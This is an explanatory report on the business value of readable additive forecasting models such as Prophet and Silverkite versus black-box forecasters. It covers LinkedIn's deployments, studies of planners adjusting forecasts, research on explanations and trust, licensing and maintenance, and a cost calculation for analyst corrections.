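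PatchDecomp splits a forecast into contributions from its inputs. It divides the history of each variable, and the known future of variables such as forecast demand, into patches of 24 hours. The network processes each patch separately, combines them with a single attention step and then applies only linear operations, so the forecast splits exactly into one contribution per patch. On the electricity markets, an analyst can see how much yesterday's prices or tomorrow's forecast demand contributed to the forecast. In all five markets, Tomioka and Yoshimura found that substituting average values for the patches with the largest contributions changed the forecasts more than substituting them for random patches. Repeated training runs also emphasised roughly the same patches.

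These contributions differ from the components of a regression. The shop's model subtracts 150 orders every Saturday, and an analyst can compare that number with past Saturdays or change it. PatchDecomp would attribute a Saturday forecast to last Saturday's orders, yesterday's orders and the weekday input, in proportions that it recomputes for each forecast. Its attention weights add up to 1, so an unusual value in one patch can also change the contributions of the others. Neither design has a separate trend whose slope an analyst could change on the day a competitor opens.

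## What readable forecasts are worth in business

With an additive model, the shop's analyst can change the trend on the day a competitor opens. If a black-box forecaster would otherwise be more accurate, choosing the additive model makes the shop's forecasts slightly worse every day. The additive model is then worthwhile only if the shop's staff use its components well.

### Uses for the components

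The simplest use of a readable forecast is to check its assumptions before acting on it. A manager planning next year's recruitment can see from the trend component that the forecast assumes growth of 0.5 orders a day. The holiday component shows whether the forecast already allows for a coming event. Without that information, a planner may add 100 orders for a promotion that the forecast already includes. Researchers call this double counting (Feddersen, 2024, *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*).

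Components also show why a forecast changed after retraining. Suppose orders don't fall on day 705, a public holiday, and the shop refits its model the next day. The forecast for day 730, also a holiday, rises from 1,515 to about 1,529. The plots show that the trend and the Saturday effect have barely changed, while the holiday effect has shrunk from −300 to −286 because it is now averaged over 21 holidays instead of 20. The manager can then ask whether day 705 was an exception.

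Additive and black-box models differ most in how a planner corrects a known error. A planner can overwrite a black-box forecast, but only one date at a time. In an additive model, entering a competitor's opening as a changepoint lowers the forecast for every later date, and by more the further ahead the date is. Testing a scenario, such as a larger advertising budget, also takes only a change to the inputs.

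### LinkedIn's deployments

LinkedIn has published the fullest account of readable forecasts in use. Hosseini and colleagues designed their model around the needs of the finance staff in LinkedIn's advertising business. The staff wanted lags to make the next-day forecast more accurate, columns for the jumps at the start and end of months and quarters, changepoints for large product launches, and a way to label faulty data so that the model would ignore it. They also needed the next-day forecast's average error to be below 2% so that they could catch revenue problems quickly.

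In an internal test, Silverkite met that requirement, and its error on revenue metrics was 75% lower than Prophet's. The company reported these results itself, without giving the number of series, the horizon or Prophet's settings. The gap was much smaller in LinkedIn's public benchmark on page views, bike rentals and traffic, at 18% one day ahead. The finance staff had asked for lags and month-end columns, which Prophet does not include by default, so revenue may have been unusually hard for it to forecast. Both models are readable, so the test does not measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring readability.

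The advertising forecasts cover more than thirty metrics, from one day to six months ahead. Daily emails compare them with targets and flag any value outside its prediction interval. To find the source of a problem, staff look at forecasts for related measures of supply and demand. The shop could do the same by forecasting website visits as well as orders. If orders fall 300 short of their forecast while visits match theirs, the fault probably lies in the checkout or the prices. This method needs accurate forecasts of several series but not their components, so a black-box forecaster could support it too.

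Forecasts for LinkedIn's Premium subscriptions detected anomalies that an older week-over-week rule had missed. The half-year revenue forecasts beat the manual ones, partly because the model detected a rise in growth earlier. The library has since gained a module that tunes the alerts. According to Hosseini and colleagues' package page, users can set it to catch at least 80% of known anomalies with as few false alarms as possible, and to ignore deviations too small to matter to the business.

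LinkedIn's other main use of Silverkite is deciding how many servers each service needs. An automatic system uses Silverkite's forecasts of peak load to make hundreds of adjustments a day. LinkedIn reports savings of millions of dollars and far fewer incidents caused by a lack of capacity, but the comparison is with an earlier manual process that tended to allocate too many servers. Nobody reads component plots for hundreds of adjustments a day, so the benefit comes mostly from automation, speed and adequate accuracy. Readability matters mainly when an engineer has to investigate a bad adjustment.

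### The analyst in the loop

Taylor and Letham call their procedure for reviewing large numbers of forecasts analyst-in-the-loop. It divides the work between software and people:

1. The software fits Prophet alongside simple automatic methods, such as repeating the last value, exponential smoothing and ARIMA.
2. It runs them all from a series of past dates and records their errors at each horizon.
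3. It flags the forecasts with suspicious errors and puts them in order of priority.
4. An analyst looks at the plots, changes the model if necessary and runs it again.

The pattern of errors suggests what to change:

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prophet does much worse than the simple methods | Wrong type of trend or seasonality | Change the growth or seasonal settings |
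| Every method misses badly on the same date | An outlier in the history | Remove that date |
| The error jumps from one test date to the next | The process itself has changed | Add a changepoint, or model the two phases separately |

The analyst adjusts a few settings: the ceiling on growth, the dates of changepoints and holidays, and the penalty scales for the trend, seasonality and holidays. Lowering the ceiling lowers the forecast and can even turn growth into decline. Adjusting these settings doesn't require training in statistics, but an analyst who keeps changing them until the errors on past data look small is overfitting by hand.

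Taylor and Letham illustrate the procedure with the number of events people created on Facebook. Prophet with default settings had a lower error than five automatic methods when forecasting 180 days ahead from 11 past dates. They say that adding changepoints and removing outliers fixes most of the problems they meet, but they do not report how much the analysts' changes improved accuracy.

### An experiment with Prophet's components

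Feddersen tested whether people adjust forecasts better when they can see the components. The 230 participants who remained after exclusions came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They lived in the United States and worked in management or sales, or were students aiming for such jobs. Each played a product manager who could change Prophet's 14-day forecasts for three Walmart food products before approving them. They earned 20 cents for every percentage point by which their changes reduced Prophet's error, up to a dollar per product.

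One group saw only the sales history and the forecast. A second group could also move a bar to any date to see the level, the weekly and yearly effects, and any event. A third group saw the same components and could redraw them, for example by dragging the Monday effect up or down.

| Screen | Forecasts changed | Size of changes | Error relative to Prophet | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 0.38 | 1.07 | 5.13 |
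| Components visible | 78% | 0.25 | 1.05 | 4.74 |
| Components visible and editable | 62% | 0.32 | 1.08 | 4.31 |

People who saw the components changed the forecasts by about a third less than those who did not, measured as a fraction of the total change that would have made the forecast perfect. On every screen, the changes made the forecasts worse on average, by 5% to 8%. The differences in error between the groups were not statistically significant.

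Results varied least among people who could see the components but not edit them, and most among those who could edit them. The editing group made four of the five largest changes, all four by redrawing components. Dragging one weekly effect moves the forecast for that weekday in every week, which makes components useful but also magnifies mistakes. The editing group also reported the lowest understanding of the model, while the group that received no explanation reported the highest. Feddersen attributes this to "ignorance is bliss".

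The adjustments did help where the forecast was poor. One product's forecast was visibly too low, and people improved it considerably. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy only for products where Prophet had done worse than simple exponential smoothing. This supports Taylor and Letham's rule of sending an analyst the forecasts that are less accurate than a simple method's.

The experiment is a hard test because participants knew only the products' sales history, so the best response to most forecasts was to leave them alone. In an early version that was closer to real planning, Feddersen raised one product's Monday sales by 30% and cut its Tuesday sales by 20% over the last 16 weeks without updating the model. He told participants that sales on those two days had recently fluctuated, and the natural correction would have been to edit the weekly component. He dropped this version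 because some of the ten people in a pre-test found the task overwhelming, so the final experiment doesn't cover the situation where readable components should help most. The task without explanations took less time and so paid more per hour, which may have attracted more experienced workers and affected the results.

Many participants in the pre-test did not understand the "trend" line in the component plot, because it was usually flat and they expected a trend to go up or down. Feddersen renamed it the "general level of sales".

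### What planners do with forecasts

Evidence from companies is only slightly more encouraging. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments reduced error and bias for just over half of the products. Lowering a forecast usually helped, particularly when the reduction was large. The study found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. A statistical correction for the planners' habitual bias improved the adjusted forecasts.

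A company can therefore gain by making casual adjustments harder. Feddersen's review cites a 2000 experiment by Goodwin in which people had to request an adjustment explicitly or give a reason for it. They made fewer harmful changes and kept the beneficial ones. An additive model suits this rule because adding a dated column for a promotion records the reason in the model, whereas overwriting a number does not.

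Planners may also refuse to use a forecast they can't influence. Feddersen and Cleophas report that people tend to regard human errors as random and correctable but algorithmic errors as systematic, and that they want the power to overrule in high-stakes decisions. According to Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (2026), managers react more critically to a poor forecast when it comes from AI, and make larger adjustments. A black box's benchmark accuracy doesn't help the shop if staff go back to a spreadsheet after one bad week.

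### Whether explanations improve trust or decisions

Experiments outside forecasting have given mixed results on whether explanations solve this problem. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method that chooses which settings to try next. All three formats (rules, pictures and text) raised people's scores on a trust questionnaire. With rules, the average rose from 56.4 to 59.9, an increase of less than half the standard deviation between people. Such scores measure what people say about a system, and people can trust a bad forecast as easily as a good one.

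*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared two kinds of counterfactual explanation, which describe how the inputs would have to differ for the output to change. Explanations that gave a range of values improved understanding and trust over a control group, but those that gave a single value did not significantly improve either. For an additive forecast, the equivalent would be telling the shop's manager which range of advertising budgets keeps orders below the warehouse's capacity, which is easy to calculate with a linear model.

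Other results are negative. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) set out to measure how explanations affect trust, but found in two studies that participants often spent very little time on them, especially when the AI's suggestion matched what they already thought. Explanations can also strengthen prior beliefs. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports a field experiment in which only one of two groups of counsellors saw Shapley values for an algorithm's assessments. The results suggest that the explanations led counsellors to bring their existing beliefs about causes into their decisions. Component plots can lead to the same mistake, because the components can be misleading as causes even when the forecast is good.

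*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which the effect of explanations on trust ranged from none, for recommendation and news systems, to positive, for chatbots. People's impressions of an explanation also don't reliably match how much it helps them. In one image-classification study, implausible explanations led people to underestimate the system's accuracy, which gives forecasters a reason to fix a strange-looking component even if it doesn't affect the total. In a study of share-price predictions, however, explanations helped people judge when the system was right.

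### Licences, computing and upkeep

The additive libraries have more permissive licences than the weights of TimesFM-3, one of the most accurate pretrained models. Prophet uses the MIT licence and Greykite the BSD 2-Clause licence, both of which allow commercial use. According to the notice on PyPI, the index of Python packages, Google restricts the TimesFM-3 weights to non-commercial, non-production use "for the time being". Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)* lists the same non-commercial licence. The program code and the weights up to version 2.5 are under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A company could use version 2.5 instead, but its average error on fev-bench was about 12% higher than that of TimesFM-3.

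Computing is a minor cost for additive models. At the speeds LinkedIn measured on eight years of daily data, a laptop would take under seven hours to refit Silverkite on 5,000 series one after another, and just under a day to refit Prophet. TimesFM-3, a pretrained model, needs no refitting but has 330 million weights to load and run. Analysts' time costs much more than computing, because an additive model needs them to keep the holiday calendar current, record promotions, obtain forecasts of outside variables and review what the software flags.

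Both additive libraries also carry a maintenance risk. Prophet has been in maintenance mode since version 1.4.0, released on 1 August 2026, according to its repository. The maintainers will accept only bug fixes, dependency updates, and changes that bring the R version into line with the Python one. Version 1.5.0 followed on 5 October with several fixes and support for a recent version of Python.

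There has been no such announcement for Greykite, but it appears less active. ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source repositories, dates the last code update to 20 February 2025. Its later snapshot, *linkedin / greykite*, showed 13 open issues and no new code for seven months. In December 2026 the newest release was still version 1.1.0. LinkedIn's installation page recommends a Python version such as 3.10.2 and, if problems arise, an old version of the numerical library NumPy. A company can run old software safely for years in an isolated environment, but its own engineers may have to make future repairs. The model is easier to preserve than the library, because a ridge regression on hinge, Fourier, holiday and lag columns takes little code to rebuild with general-purpose tools.

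### When correction is worth the lost accuracy

Suppose the shop's additive model misses by 30 orders a day on average and a black-box forecaster by 24, roughly the gap that benchmark scores suggested. If each order of error costs 2 euros in idle staff or late deliveries, choosing the less accurate additive model costs 6 × 2 × 365 = 4,380 euros a year. An analyst spends two hours a month on the additive model at 60 euros an hour, or 1,440 euros a year.

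In return, the analyst can correct for news that neither model has seen, such as a rival's closure or a late change to a promotion. Suppose this happens four times a year, and each time the uncorrected forecast is off by a further 150 orders a day for two weeks. That is 8,400 orders of error a year, which cost 16,800 euros. The additive model pays for itself if corrections remove more than this share of the error:

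$$\frac{365\,\Delta\,c + A}{E\,c} = \frac{4{,}380+1{,}440}{16{,}800} \approx 35\%$$

Here $\Delta$ is the daily accuracy gap in orders, $c$ the cost of an order of error, $A$ the yearly cost of the analyst's time and $E$ the yearly error that the events cause. The result depends on the stakes:

| Cost of an order of error | Lost accuracy and analyst time | Cost of uncorrected events | Share that corrections must remove |
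|---|---|---|---|
| €0.20 | €1,878 | €1,680 | 112% (impossible) |
| €2 | €5,820 | €16,800 | 35% |
| €20 | €45,240 | €168,000 | 27% |

When the stakes are high, the analyst's time hardly matters, and the decision depends on how the accuracy gap compares with the errors that people can correct. At 2 euros an order, doubling the accuracy gap from 6 to 12 orders a day would raise the required share to 61%. With no gap, which is plausible for a long series with a stable seasonal pattern, 9% would be enough.

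Whether an analyst can remove 35% of the error depends on the event. In Google's conference example, adding the dates removed 58% of the error around the event, but the model could estimate the size of the effect from earlier conferences. A rival's closure may have no precedent, and the pooled studies of planners suggest that many adjustments make forecasts worse.

The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects the black-box forecast. If the shop's staff could remove 30% of the event error by overwriting the forecast numbers or by giving the black box the event as an input, both models would need the analyst's time. The additive model's only disadvantage would then be the 4,380 euros it loses through lower accuracy. To make up for that loss, it would have to remove 56% of the event error, 26 percentage points more than the black box. It is most likely to do so when an event has a lasting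 effect, such as a change in slope, because one changepoint then corrects the forecast for every later date.

Correcting forecasts one by one is hardly worthwhile for thousands of cheap products, however skilled the analyst. Suppose a retailer forecasts 5,000 products, misses by 5 units a day on each, and loses 10 cents per unit of error. The errors on each product would cost 182.50 euros a year. An analyst who spent 15 minutes a month on a product would cost 180 euros a year, so even perfect corrections would barely cover the time. A black-box forecaster that missed by 4 units instead of 5 would save 36.50 euros per product, or 182,500 euros a year, and no one would need to inspect plots.

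Such a retailer can still use an additive model for the few series that drive large decisions, such as total sales or the load on each warehouse, and let software flag the worst forecasts among the rest. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that agents built on large language models revise an initial forecast through a restricted set of actions, each backed by evidence. This would reduce review time, which could make more forecasts worth correcting, including those for cheap products. But an agent can revise a black-box forecast too, so the time saved does not by itself favour the additive model.
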